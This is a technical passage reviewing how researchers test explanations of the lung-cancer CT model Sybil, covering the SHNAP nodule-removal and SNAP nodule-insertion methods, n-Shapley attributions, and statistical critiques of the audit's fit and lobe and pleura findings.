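Language models give a real example of the gap. In one standard task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on the second sentence alone, and it was right 70% of the time. A model trained on both sentences was right 91% of the time, but it might not have been using the first sentence in many cases. To test this, the researchers rewrote the first sentence in 300 pairs so that the correct answer changed. The model trained on both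 sentences gave the new answer in 73% of these pairs, which it could not have done from the second sentence alone.

A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some full models rely on the second sentence, depending on the task and the data. Accuracy on partial inputs therefore can't show whether a full model relies on that sentence. To find out, both studies had to edit the inputs and rerun the original model.

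### What a retrained model can learn from the hole

Retraining can also go wrong because the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the right answer to the new model, as *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes. This would be a serious problem for nodules. The experimental network reached an AUC of 0.915 from little more than a nodule's outline and average density, and a hole cut exactly around a nodule has the same outline. A retrained network could probably predict cancer from the holes almost as well as from the nodules, so a faithful heatmap would seem worthless. Chetan and colleagues avoided this by moving to another part of the lung instead of cutting a hole.

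The shape of the removed area affects a retrained network's accuracy even when the area is chosen without using a model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of the pixels from each image in a collection of bird photographs. Retrained networks were right 71% of the time when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. ROAR therefore favours heatmaps with large, smooth patches. Blurring a heatmap adds no information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

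Cai and colleagues found another way that ROAR leaves useful information in the image. It removes the pixels with the highest positive values but keeps those with strongly negative ones, which can also help a new network identify the object. When they instead kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, integrated gradients did best on three small image collections, although it had done worse than random on all three under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues had reported similarly poor results for integrated gradients and other popular methods, so those results may reflect the test more than the heatmaps.

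### The case for retraining despite the objection

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one under study, but argue that if accuracy drops when certain inputs are missing, those inputs were very likely informative to the original model too.

In the example of the 100 people, no model can get more than 70% right without information from the nodules, so a model that gets 90% right must be using them. Likewise, LCP-CNN had an AUC of 0.936, while the experimental network had 0.717 for the same nodules using nearby lung. Unless that network missed a great deal of information in the lung, LCP-CNN must depend on the nodule or the tissue right next to it. These figures can't show the same for Sybil, whose input includes both lungs and everything around them.

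The reply is weaker when accuracy does not drop, because the original model may not have used the missing inputs, or other inputs may contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more of the image and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy. Such a fall would show that the last copy of the information had been removed, but not which copy the original model used.

Even the stronger argument applies only to a whole group of patients. It can show that a model must use nodules to reach its accuracy, but not whether one woman's 20% risk comes from her nodule or her emphysema.

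*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) avoids the need for a second model. It trains the model that people will use on a mixture of complete texts and texts with random words hidden, so texts with gaps resemble its training data when someone tests it. The experimental nodule network could also handle both altered and unaltered images, and its AUC on unaltered ones was only 0.010 below LCP-CNN's. Developers could train future lung models this way. For a finished model such as Sybil, researchers would instead have to make the altered scans look like its training scans, for example by replacing the nodule with generated healthy tissue.

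## Removing nodules and measuring the change in risk

Sobieski and colleagues test Sybil, without changing the model, by replacing nodules in the scan with generated lung tissue and recording how the logit changes. In their view, the existing accuracy studies show that Sybil works but not "why or when it might fail", and only intervening on the scan can show that.

When a researcher removes a nodule from a scan, everything else about the patient stays the same. Sybil is a fixed program, so any change in its output must come from the edit. However, the edit may have changed something besides the nodule.

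Sobieski and colleagues argue that some earlier explanation methods keep the altered images realistic but score each feature separately, while others measure how features act together but use images unlike any real scan. Counterfactual images, which a generator changes until the model's prediction flips, are realistic but don't isolate the effect of any one feature. The Centre for Credible AI (2026), where two of the audit's authors work, adds that general-purpose explanation methods may miss important risks in medical models.

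SHNAP (Shapley Nodule Attribution Profiles), the removal method, produces its own attribution rather than grading an existing heatmap. It gives one number for each nodule and one for each pair of nodules. It comes with the bold hypothesis that, in any one scan, Sybil's logit is close to the sum of a background term, the nodules' separate effects and the interactions between pairs.

### Filling the hole with lung tissue

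To remove a nodule, Sobieski and colleagues mask it and use a generator to fill the hole, which is known as inpainting. The generator is a diffusion bridge, a type of diffusion model. In ordinary diffusion training, a computer adds noise to real images in small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. The network can then produce a new image from pure noise. In a diffusion bridge, the steps end at the same scan with a hole in it instead of at pure noise, so the network learns to turn a scan with a hole into a complete one.

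For each voxel, the process that the network learns to reverse is

inside the mask: x(t) = α(t)·x(0) + √β(t)·ε

outside the mask: x(t) = x(0)

Here x(0) is the voxel's original density, ε is random noise and β(t) sets the strength of the noise. As t goes from 0 to 1, α(t) falls from 1 to 0, so none of the original density remains at t = 1. The network then works backwards from t = 1 to t = 0 in 100 steps, guided by the tissue around the hole. Voxels outside the mask keep their exact values throughout, so an edit can affect Sybil's score only through the voxels inside it.

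A whole CT scan is too large to train on, so Sobieski and colleagues used random blocks of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels from the NLST training scans. Each voxel measured 1 by 1 by 2 millimetres, so a block covered about 6 by 6 by 13 centimetres. For each block, software drew a smooth random blob as the mask. It picked four to seven points, added up each voxel's distances to them and applied a random cut-off, so that the blob covered at most 40% of the block. They could train on the entire collection because nobody had to mark any nodules. Training took about 1,600 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

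The network learns to fill a hole with whatever usually belongs there, without being explicitly trained to produce healthy tissue. Because nodules take up so little of the lung, a random blob nearly always hides ordinary tissue, and Sobieski and colleagues reason that the network will therefore fill in ordinary tissue when the mask covers a nodule. They also cite a theorem by Verdú, which implies that two kinds of image become harder to tell apart as the same noising process acts on both. By t = 1, a scan with the nodule and the same scan without it are indistinguishable.

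The theorem covers only the erasing of the old nodule. The rarity argument covers what replaces it, but only on average. The network fills a hole based on the surrounding tissue, and the tissue around a nodule is not typical. If the mask misses a rim of dense tissue or a few spikes, the most likely fill may be another nodule.

The network learned from the lungs of heavy smokers, so in an area full of emphysema it should fill in more emphysema rather than healthy tissue. This is an advantage for a removal test, because filling in healthy tissue would remove emphysema along with the nodule. Two radiologists who looked at filled patches could not reliably tell them from real tissue.

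### Every combination of nodules

For a scan with N nodules, SHNAP has four steps:

1. Mask and fill each nodule separately, which gives N patches.
2. Put all the patches into the scan to make the nodule-free version.
3. Put the original nodules back in every possible combination, and run Sybil on each of the 2^N versions of the scan.
4. Fit a baseline, one effect per nodule and one interaction per pair to the logits.

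For a patient with five nodules, the method requires five patches, one to replace each nodule, and 32 runs of Sybil, one for each combination of nodules kept and removed. Each run takes little compute, so the method is practical for realistic numbers of nodules, although ten nodules would require 1,024 runs. Reusing the patches also prevents chance differences between them from being mistaken for interactions between nodules, because every version of the scan without nodule A has the same patch in A's place.

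Suppose a scan has two nodules, A and B, and Sybil gives these outputs:

| Nodules left in the scan | Logit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 4.7% |
| Only A | −1 | 26.9% |
| Only B | −1 | 26.9% |
| Both | −1 | 26.9% |

Either nodule raises the logit by 2, and the other then adds nothing. The fitted equation is

logit = −3 + 2A + 2B − 2AB

where A and B are 1 if the nodule is in the scan and 0 if it is not. The baseline is −3, each nodule has an effect of +2, and the interaction is −2.

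A negative interaction, as here, means that the two nodules are partly redundant, while a positive one means that together they raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from film reviews, in which a language model treated the word "forget" as a sign of a bad review, but "never" and "forget" together as a strong sign of a good one.

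Removing either nodule alone would not change the score. Only the version without both reveals that the risk falls to 4.7%.

### The formula behind the fit

For two nodules, the four numbers can be calculated by hand. For more, Sobieski and colleagues use n-Shapley values, an extension of ordinary Shapley values introduced in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022). Here n, the size of the largest group of nodules that gets its own number, is two.

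Let v(T) be the logit when only the nodules in the set T are left in the scan. The interaction between nodules i and j is the average of

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

over all sets T of the other nodules, including the empty set. The average gives every size of T the same total weight. The effect of a single nodule is then

effect of i = Shapley value of i − ½ × (sum of i's interactions with the other nodules)

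The subtraction avoids double counting, because a Shapley value already includes half of each interaction that the nodule takes part in.

In the example, A's Shapley value is 1, the average of 2 (if A comes first) and 0 (if it comes second). Subtracting half of the interaction, −2, gives A an effect of +2. B's effect is also +2. The total is −3 + 2 + 2 − 2 = −1, which is Sybil's logit for the original scan.

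The formula printed in the audit omits the subtraction. It would give A and B effects of 1 each. These would cancel the interaction of −2, leaving a total of −3, as if the nodules had no effect. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that these uncorrected values, known as the Shapley interaction index, generally do not add up to the model's output.

The mistake is probably only in the paper's text. Sobieski and colleagues say that their values add up to the full output, which is true only of the corrected values, and their code extends a software package that can compute them. Readers who want to repeat the audit should still use the formula from Bordt and von Luxburg.

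### The nodules' share of the risk

To summarise a scan in one number, Sobieski and colleagues convert the logits to probabilities and calculate what they call the relative nodule contribution:

nodule share = (risk − risk without nodules) / risk

In the example, the share is (0.269 − 0.047) / 0.269, or about 82%. The share is negative if Sybil predicts a higher risk after the nodules are removed.

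The share depends on the background as well as on the nodules. Suppose the same two nodules were in a patient whose baseline logit was +1 instead of −3. They would still add 2 to the logit, but the risk would rise from 73% to 95%, and the share would be 23%. A low share can therefore mean either that the nodules had little effect or that the risk was already high without them, and the effects in logits distinguish the two cases.

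Calculating the share requires only two runs of Sybil, one on the original scan and one on the nodule-free version. The shares for individual cases in the audit are therefore valid even if the hypothesis that the nodules' effects are additive is wrong.

These risks come from Sybil's base hazard alone. Across one of the audit's two sets of scans, the base hazard had a correlation of 0.90 with the one-year risk and 0.97 with the six-year risk. But removing a nodule from a scan may also change the yearly increments that Sybil adds to the base hazard, and the share doesn't include those changes.

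### The two sets of scans

Sobieski and colleagues applied SHNAP to a public set of scans and a private one. The public set, LUNA25, is a selection of scans from the NLST. According to Radboud University Medical Center's *The LUNA25 Challenge* (2025), it has annotations for 555 malignant and 5,608 benign nodules in 4,069 scans of 2,120 patients. The diagnoses are reliable because biopsies confirmed the cancers and the benign nodules had remained stable for two years.

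The private set, iLDCT, has 243 scans of 145 patients, with more severe cases than a screening trial would have. It did not come from the NLST, so it also tests Sybil on scans unlike those it was trained on.

The masks are more precise for iLDCT, where two expert radiologists outlined every annotated nodule. LUNA25 gives only the coordinates of each nodule's centre, so Sobieski and colleagues used a sphere around that point as the mask. If the sphere is too small, part of the nodule remains and the score may fall by less than it should. A sphere that is too large also replaces blood vessels or lung lining, so the measured effect includes the effect of removing them.

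The annotations may also be incomplete. *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*, by Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, describes the contest for which LUNA25 supplied the training data. The contest's best AI system judged single nodules better than 65 radiologists did on average (AUC 0.78 against 0.70). Such a contest requires a reliable diagnosis for each included nodule, but not an annotation for every nodule in every scan. Any unannotated nodule stays in SHNAP's "nodule-free" version and counts as background, which would usually make the nodules' share look too small.

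### How much the good fit proves

To test their hypothesis, Sobieski and colleagues ran SHNAP on all the iLDCT scans and on the test portion of LUNA25. They measured the fit in each scan by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean logit)

with both sums taken over all 2^N versions of the scan. A perfect fit has an R² of 1. Using only single-nodule effects, most scans had an R² of about 1. Adding the interactions removed nearly all of the poor fits that remained. They conclude that the results strongly support the hypothesis.

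Arithmetic guarantees much of this result. A scan with one nodule has two versions and therefore two logits. The fit has two free parameters, the baseline and the nodule's effect, so it always matches both logits exactly. With two nodules, the pairwise fit has four parameters for four logits. On these scans, R² would be 1 even if a program returned a random number for each version. Bordt and von Luxburg prove the general rule that n-Shapley values reproduce any function exactly once n equals the number of features.

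| Nodules | Versions of the scan | Numbers in the pairwise fit | Versions left over to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 16 |

Only scans with three or more nodules can test the pairwise model. LUNA25 averages about 1.5 annotated nodules per scan. If each of its 4,069 scans has at least one, 2,094 nodules are left over, and each scan with three or more nodules takes at least two of them. So at most 1,047 scans, or 26%, have three or more. For the other scans, at least 74% of the dataset, the pairwise model fits perfectly whatever risks Sybil predicts.

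The result for single-nodule effects is harder to dismiss, because scans with two nodules test it. In the two-nodule example, leaving out the interaction would reduce R² from 1 to 0.33. But given the counts, up to three quarters of the scans could have only one nodule, in which case most scans would automatically have a perfect fit. These limits apply to LUNA25 as a whole, and the test portion could differ somewhat.

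The remedy is to report R² separately for scans with one, two, and three or more nodules, but Sobieski and colleagues give only one distribution for each dataset. A high R² in scans with many nodules would be informative because not every model is close to additive. On a dataset about people's incomes, for example, Bordt and von Luxburg found that the predictions of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, relied on interactions among many features at once.

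A high R² can also hide interactions when one nodule dominates. If one nodule adds 3 to the logit and four others add almost nothing, nearly all the variation comes from the first, so the fit will be good even if the other four interact in complicated ways. Those interactions may not matter to a doctor, but an explanation of how Sybil works should account for them.

Sobieski and colleagues attribute most of the remaining poor fits to unusually large nodules, which their generator has trouble replacing. This may be right, but R² doesn't measure the quality of the edits. It would still be 1 if someone replaced a scan's only nodule with a solid white cube.

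They also conclude more broadly that, if the hypothesis holds, Sybil treats nodules as separate units whose effects are independent of the background. This does not follow, because SHNAP fits each scan separately. If a nodule raised the score only when there was emphysema around it, the fit could still be perfect in every patient, with a large effect in some and none in others. Testing independence would require inserting the same nodule into different patients' scans.

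### Whether the values are the least-squares fit

The least-squares fit to Sybil's logits, meaning the one with the smallest total squared error, depends on how much weight each version of the scan gets. There are therefore many such fits, although Sobieski and colleagues describe n-Shapley values as the unique one.

Tsai and colleagues show that equal weights give values they call Faith-Banzhaf. The weights behind ordinary Shapley values, when used to fit the single effects and interactions together, give Faith-Shap. Pairwise n-Shapley values are neither of these. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that they come from two fits in sequence. The first finds the best single effects, and the second uses different weights to find the interactions that best explain what is left over.

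With one or two nodules, the choice makes no difference because every pairwise fit is exact. It matters from three nodules onwards. Suppose a scan has three nodules, and the logit is −3 with none of them and −1 with any one, two or three:

| Nodules left in | Sybil's logit | n-Shapley fit | Equal-weight fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −3 | −2.75 |
| Any one | −1 | −1.33 | −1.25 |
| Any two | −1 | −0.67 | −0.75 |
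| All three | −1 | −1 | −1.25 |
| R² | | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The equal-weight fit has the higher R², as it always will when the two fits differ, because R² counts every version of the scan equally. The error in the audit therefore doesn't make Sybil look more additive than it is. If anything, the best pairwise model fits slightly better than Sobieski and colleagues report.

Still, a good reason to prefer n-Shapley values is that they always match the model's output exactly on the original scan and the nodule-free version, the two scans that matter most to someone reading the explanation. In this example, the equal-weight fit is off by a quarter of a logit on both.

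The example also suggests that scans with three nodules can show when a model departs from the pairwise pattern. A model that responds fully to the first nodule and ignores the rest, as a simple form of max pooling would, gets an R² of 0.81, well below the values near 1 that Sobieski and colleagues found in most scans.

### Two false alarms

Sobieski and colleagues then use SHNAP to examine individual patients. They chose the cases themselves, so the cases can show that a kind of error occurs but not how often. They also set the threshold for a positive result low enough to catch at least 95% of cancers, which makes some false alarms inevitable.

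In the first false alarm, the patient had five benign nodules, which together accounted for 60% of the predicted risk. Nearly all of this came from a large, dense nodule in the upper right lung. Two smaller nodules in the left lung had almost no effect. Sobieski and colleagues find this reasonable because the large nodule looked highly suspicious, while small nodules scattered through the lungs are more typical of an old infection than of cancer. Doctors knew that the large nodule was benign only because it had stayed stable for several years, and Sybil couldn't use that history because it processes one scan at a time.

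An accuracy study would count this scan only as an error. The removal test shows that the error came mainly from a nodule that might have worried a radiologist. Removing all five nodules left the other 40% of the risk, and the test can't show which part of the background it came from.

In the second false alarm, the nodules' share was 78%, most of it from a single nodule with a dense centre and a hazy ground-glass area. An invasive adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, can look like this, but so can pneumonia. Again, Sobieski and colleagues consider the high score a justifiable precaution.

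The researchers changed their assessment after seeing follow-up scans of the same patient over three years. Sybil's score came to depend on a different nodule, and the nodule that had initially dominated the score now had little effect. The second nodule was also suspicious, but the researchers consider the shift a dangerous inconsistency that makes the model untrustworthy.

That judgement depends on whether the nodules changed between scans. If the first one was pneumonia, it may have shrunk or faded, and a model that still gave it the same weight would be wrong. The shift is a fault only if both nodules looked much the same from year to year. A researcher could check this by transplanting the later version of each nodule into the first scan. If the score changed, the nodules' appearance would explain at least part of the shift. If it stayed the same, the cause would have to be something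 else in the later scans.

### A missed cancer near the lung lining

In the most worrying of these cases, Sybil gave far too low a risk to a patient with cancer. The scan showed two nodules, both close to the pleura, the thin lining around the lung. One was spiculated, and Sybil correctly gave it more weight than the other, but together the nodules accounted for only 11% of an already low risk.

Sybil could respond strongly to a cancer and still give a low score if the background risk were very low. For example, if the baseline logit were −6 and the nodules raised it to −3, the risk would still be under 5%, but the nodules' share of it would be about 95%. In this patient the share was 11%. Provided that the edit removed the nodules completely, this rules out that explanation for the low score and means that Sybil would have given nearly the same score without any nodules.

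The same thing happened in another patient, whose scans showed a malignant nodule at the pleura in consecutive years. The nodule had a negligible effect on the predicted risk each time, so the failure was not limited to one scan. This weakness is especially serious because adenocarcinomas often grow near the edge of the lung.

Sobieski and colleagues suspect that something in Sybil suppresses its response to nodules near the pleura. These cases fit that explanation, but removal can't confirm it, because the nodules may have had little effect due to their size, density or shape, or the tissue around them. Removing a nodule measures its effect only where it grew, so a researcher has to insert the same nodule elsewhere to find out whether location is the cause.

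## Inserting nodules at chosen places in the lung

A researcher can test whether location explains the missed cancers near the pleura by inserting the same nodule in the middle of a lung, against the pleura, or in another patient's chest. If the risk score rises by different amounts, the nodule's appearance can't be the reason, as long as the editing has not altered it.

Researchers first made synthetic nodules for purposes other than testing attribution methods. By 2017 they were copying lesions between CT scans to get more training data for detection software, according to *iTrialSpace* (Tushar, Momy and colleagues, 2026). *NodMAISI* (2025) found that synthetic nodules help cancer classifiers most when real scans are scarce. Other researchers studied forgery. *M3Dsynth* (Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) produced 8,577 manipulated scans to train software to detect tampering, and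 its fake nodules fooled a diagnostic tool.

### How SNAP inserts a nodule

Sobieski and colleagues call their insertion method SNAP (Substitutive Nodule Attribution Probing). It uses the same generator as their removal test and has five steps:

1. Cut a real nodule out of one patient's scan.
2. Paste it at the chosen point c in another patient's scan.
3. Add noise to the pasted tissue up to a level of 0.3, on a scale where 0 is no noise and 1 leaves nothing of the original.
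4. Run the generator from 0.3 back to 0, so that it removes the noise and blends the nodule into its new surroundings.
5. Run Sybil on the edited scan and on the untouched scan, and subtract.

The difference in logits, ψ(c), is the insertion effect at point c. A ψ of 2 would raise a patient's predicted risk from 2% to 13%.

Without noise, the inserted nodule keeps its exact appearance but has a visible seam where tissue from one patient meets tissue from another. Adding noise lets the generator repair the seam but also change the nodule. At noise level 1, SNAP would be the same as the removal test. Two radiologists compared originals with inserted copies at 11 noise levels, and 0.3 gave the best balance between repairing the seam and preserving the nodule.

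The generator tends to produce ordinary tissue, which makes removal possible, but during insertion it can make the nodule look more like ordinary tissue too. At level 0.3 it could still smooth out fine spikes, for example, and it might do so more in some parts of the lung than in others. SNAP would then underestimate Sybil's response to the original nodule.

### Five thousand insertions in one patient

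Sobieski and colleagues inserted one malignant nodule at more than 5,000 points in a single patient's lungs and mapped the results. Unlike a heatmap, this map shows how much the nodule would raise the score at each point.

Sobieski and colleagues single out three points. The nodule raised Sybil's score strongly at the base of the lung and less near the pleura. At the third point, Sybil failed to detect the nodule, and they suspect that the surrounding tissue hid it. They conclude that Sybil's response varies smoothly through most of the lung but can fail locally.

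Earlier experiments on photographs found similar failures. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), researchers moved a cut-out elephant around a picture of a living room. An object detector found the elephant in some positions, missed it in others and once labelled it a chair. The elephant also changed the labels of objects it did not touch. An inserted nodule could have remote effects in Sybil too, because more attention weight on the nodule means less weight elsewhere. ψ includes any such effects.

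Some smoothness in the map is expected, because neighbouring insertions often change the same cells of Sybil's internal grid. Each cell is about 2 centimetres wide, while 5,000 points are only about 1 centimetre apart if the lungs hold 5 litres. A sudden failure at one point is more surprising, but it could come from the random noise in that insertion. Repeating the insertion there with new noise would show whether the location or the noise caused the failure.

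### Stronger responses in the upper lobes

To look for patterns across patients, Sobieski and colleagues inserted 20 nodules, ten malignant and ten benign, into 12 scans. They inserted each nodule at about 900 points in each scan, roughly 200,000 insertions in all, and grouped the effects by lobe (upper, middle and lower in the right lung, upper and lower in the left).

The nodules raised the score more in the upper lobes than in the middle and lower lobes (p ≤ 0.009). The increase did not differ detectably between the right middle lobe and the lower lobes, or between the left and right sides.

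This agrees with the Brock model, which assigns a higher risk to nodules in an upper lobe. Data from several countries support the pattern. In *Participation and Yield of a Lung Cancer Screening Program in Hebei, China*, 61% of the cancers but only 42% of the benign nodules were in the upper lobes.

Sobieski and colleagues say that Sybil's preference matches clinical standards perfectly, but they compare only its direction. Its size matters too, because a model could be right to favour the upper lobes and still favour them far too much. *Malignancy risk estimation of pulmonary nodules in screening CTs* has the figures for a rough benchmark:

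| Nodules | In an upper lobe | Elsewhere | Advantage of an upper lobe, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 39 | 23 | |
| Benign, chosen at random | 50 | 70 | log((39/23) / (50/70)) = 0.86 |
| Benign, matched for size | 64 | 54 | log((39/23) / (64/54)) = 0.36 |

The size-matched figure is the better benchmark for SNAP because SNAP moves a nodule without changing its size. It suggests that an upper-lobe location should add about 0.4 to the logit, although with so few nodules the true value could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.0. If Sybil added 2, it would be overestimating the risk in the upper lobes.

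### Twelve patients and 200,000 insertions

Two insertions of the same nodule a centimetre apart in the same patient share most of the surrounding tissue, so the second adds little new information. Even trivial differences would be statistically significant in a test that treated all 200,000 insertions as independent. Grouping the insertions by lobe reduces this problem. If Sobieski and colleagues averaged the effects for each patient, nodule and lobe, they had 1,200 values. But these values still come from only 12 patients, which limits how certain any claim about Sybil's behaviour on patients in general can be.

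A simple check would be to calculate the difference between upper and lower lobes separately for each patient. If Sybil were equally likely to score either lobe higher, the chance that all 12 differences would have the same sign would be 1 in 2,048. Repeating the check for each of the 20 nodules would show whether a few of them produced the result.

In *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?*, Koser, Kirscher and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial nodules into 55 scans and tested seven models that answer written questions about a scan. For each type of nodule, they averaged the results within each scan before calculating the uncertainty, so they had 55 observations however many insertions they made.

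They also compared the size of the effect with the differences between patients. For a constant shift in the score, the AUC is roughly

AUC ≈ Φ(μ / (σ√2))

where μ is the average rise after insertion, σ is the standard deviation of the scores between patients before insertion, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 20-millimetre nodule raised the score of one model, MedGemma 1.5, in 94% of cases. But the average rise was only 0.81σ, which gives an AUC of 0.72. The model responded reliably, yet too weakly to separate patients with a nodule from those without one. Sobieski and colleagues do not make this comparison for Sybil, so its lobe preference could be statistically clear but small next to the ordinary differences between patients.

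### Whether Sybil treats patients alike

Sobieski and colleagues tested their lobe results with a two-way analysis of variance, which divides the variation in ψ into a patient part, a lobe part, and a patient-by-lobe part that is large if the lobe pattern differs between patients. The first two were significant (p < 0.001), while the patient-by-lobe part had a p-value of about 1.0. They conclude that the lobe preference is a property of Sybil and doesn't depend on the patient.

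The p-value does not prove this, because a high p-value means only that the test found no difference, which can also happen when the test is weak. A p-value of almost exactly 1 is also odd. If the patients' lobe patterns were identical, every p-value between 0 and 1 would be equally likely, so one near 1 would be as rare as one near 0. Such a value means that the patterns looked more alike than we would expect from random variation. Ozgur (2016), in *Unusually Small F-Statistic in Analysis of Variance and Regression Analysis*, treats such results as a warning about the design of an experiment.

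A likely cause is that the analysis had no term for the nodule. Some nodules raise the score much more than others wherever they are, and a two-way analysis counts these differences as random noise. The same 20 nodules went into every patient and every lobe, so the differences cancel out when the test compares patients. The test therefore greatly overestimates the noise in that comparison, which makes a real difference between patients harder to detect.

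Suppose the effects of the nodules have a variance of 4, the remaining random variation has a variance of 0.5, and the patients' lobe patterns really do differ, with a variance of 0.1. The test compares 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.5 with its estimate of the noise:

| Analysis | Patient-by-lobe variation | Estimated noise | Ratio (F) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule differences counted as noise | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
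| Nodule differences taken out | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 | below 0.001 |

The same data would look like near-perfect agreement in the first analysis and clear disagreement in the second. Adding the nodule as a third factor would fix this. To show that patients are alike, researchers would also have to choose a margin in advance, such as 0.2 logits, and show that patients differ by less than that. The claim that left versus right makes no difference to Sybil's output would need the same kind of test.

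The audit found a significant effect of the patient on ψ, which Sobieski and colleagues take to mean that some patients naturally trigger higher risks. But ψ is a change from the patient's own score, so a high starting score cannot explain the effect directly. The same nodules raised the logit more in some patients than in others, which counts against their earlier conclusion that Sybil treats nodules independently of the background. Max pooling could cause this dependence on the background, just as it can make one nodule mask another.

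In other models, the surroundings can matter more than the nodule. Tushar and colleagues transplanted nodules between scans from different datasets and asked models to classify their size. The accuracy of one model, BiomedCLIP, varied by 29.3 percentage points depending on the receiving scan's dataset, but by only 3.3 points depending on the nodule's. For an earlier version of MedGemma, the figures were 13.4 and 4.0 points. But their generator redrew the entire scan rather than just the nodule, and the datasets differ in more than anatomy, so these figures probably overstate the effect of the patient's body.

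### Weaker responses near the lung lining

Sobieski and colleagues used the insertions to test their suspicion about the pleura. In a linear regression, ψ increased with distance from the pleura (p < 0.001). Distance alone explained 7.1% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.27), and adding interactions with the identity of the nodule raised this to 45.5%. They report that malignant nodules have less effect the closer they are to the pleura, while benign ones keep their effect, and they call this a radial sensitivity bias.

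The rise to 45.5% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose one nodule adds 3 to the logit everywhere and another adds 0.5 everywhere. Including nodule identity in the regression would raise the explained variance to 100%, even though distance doesn't change the effect of either nodule. A fairer test would first fit a separate average effect for each nodule, then measure how much the fit improves when each nodule also gets its own slope.

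The p-value doesn't help much either. With 200,000 insertions treated as independent, distance would be significant at p < 0.001 even if it explained only 0.01% of the variance. Sobieski and colleagues do not report the slope, which would be more useful because it measures how much a nodule's effect falls, in logits, per millimetre of distance.

On the other hand, a straight line may understate the problem. Plots of the effects of several nodules against distance in one patient show curved trends. If most of the loss occurs within the last few millimetres before the edge, it will explain little of the variance across the whole lung, however severe it is.

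Most nodules are near the edge of the lung. Tushar and colleagues compiled 13,140 nodules from seven public datasets and found a median distance to the pleura of 5.8 millimetres. Depending on the dataset, 91% to 99% of the nodules were in the outer part of the lung. Insertions spread evenly through the lung include many deep points where nodules seldom grow, so the average over all insertions would overstate Sybil's sensitivity to nodules in their usual places.

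### The zero-padding hypothesis

Sobieski and colleagues suggest that the weaker response comes from zero-padding. When a network's filter reaches the edge of an image, it needs values from beyond the edge, and the software usually supplies zeros. This happens at layer after layer, and the zeros may weaken the network's response to anything near the edge. Sobieski and colleagues do not test this hypothesis.

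In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that would find a light in one video frame and miss it in the next. They tested the detector with a light at each position in the image and found a blind band near the top, where one clearly visible light scored only 7%. The detector found the light again when they moved the picture up or down. The blind band disappeared when they replaced the zeros padding the image with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Such effects may be common. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that networks use between 1% and 3% of their complexity for the signal from the edge.

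This explanation is hard to apply to Sybil because the pleura is not at the edge of the image. The chest wall, and usually some air outside the body, lie between them. Padding could still affect the lungs, because its influence spreads inwards. On a grid with 2-centimetre cells, each filter three cells wide spreads it one cell further, so three such filters in a row would spread it 6 centimetres. But then Sybil's response should depend on the distance to the edge of the image rather than to the pleura. The pleura also covers the side of each lung that faces the heart, near the middle of the image. If nodules there have a weak effect too, padding is unlikely to be the main cause. Sobieski and colleagues could check this with the insertions they have already made.

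### Other explanations and how to separate them

The weaker response might come from the editing instead of the model. A 20-millimetre nodule centred 5 millimetres from the pleura would have about 16% of its volume outside the lung, while a 6-millimetre nodule centred there would fit completely. Sobieski and colleagues used lung outlines to keep inserted nodules inside the lungs. If the software trimmed nodules that didn't fit, large nodules would have lost tissue near the pleura. If it checked only that the centre was inside, part of the nodule would have merged with the chest wall muscle, which has a similar density. Either problem could make malignant nodules, which tend to be larger, seem to lose their effect near the pleura while benign ones kept theirs.

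Other insertion studies can't settle this because they avoided the area near the pleura. Koser and colleagues kept the edge of each artificial nodule at least 2 millimetres inside the lung and excluded real nodules that touched the pleura. Tushar and colleagues also required a distance of at least 2 millimetres. Although the missed cancers from the removal test were hand-picked, they are better evidence that the problem lies in Sybil, because those nodules were real and in their original places.

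Another possibility is that Sybil saw too few cancers near the pleura during training. This is unlikely, at least for nodules in general. LUNA25 comes from the same trial as Sybil's training scans, and 98.9% of its nodules were in the outer part of the lung, so the deep insertions are in the more unusual position.

Sybil may also have learned a real medical pattern. According to *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, which explains the rules of Australia's screening programme, a solid, smooth nodule under 10 millimetres that touches the pleura and is oval, lens-shaped or triangular is very likely to be a harmless lymph node. The programme does not use the Brock model for these nodules. In *A 10-Year Comprehensive, Single-Center, Retrospective Analysis on Juxtapleural Nodules*, doctors had reason to suspect cancer in fewer than 1% of 85,435 patient encounters. A model trained on such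 patients could reasonably learn to discount nodules at the pleura. But it should discount small, smooth ones most, whereas Sobieski and colleagues found the loss in malignant nodules.

Two experiments would separate most of these explanations. In the first, a researcher moves the lung further from the edge of the image by shifting the scan within its frame and adding air on one side. The nodule and its surroundings stay the same. Sybil scores the shifted scan with and without the nodule, so that any effect of the shift itself cancels out. In the second, the researcher removes a real nodule at the pleura and puts it back in the same place with SNAP.

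| Cause of the weaker response | After shifting the scan | After removing the nodule and putting it back |
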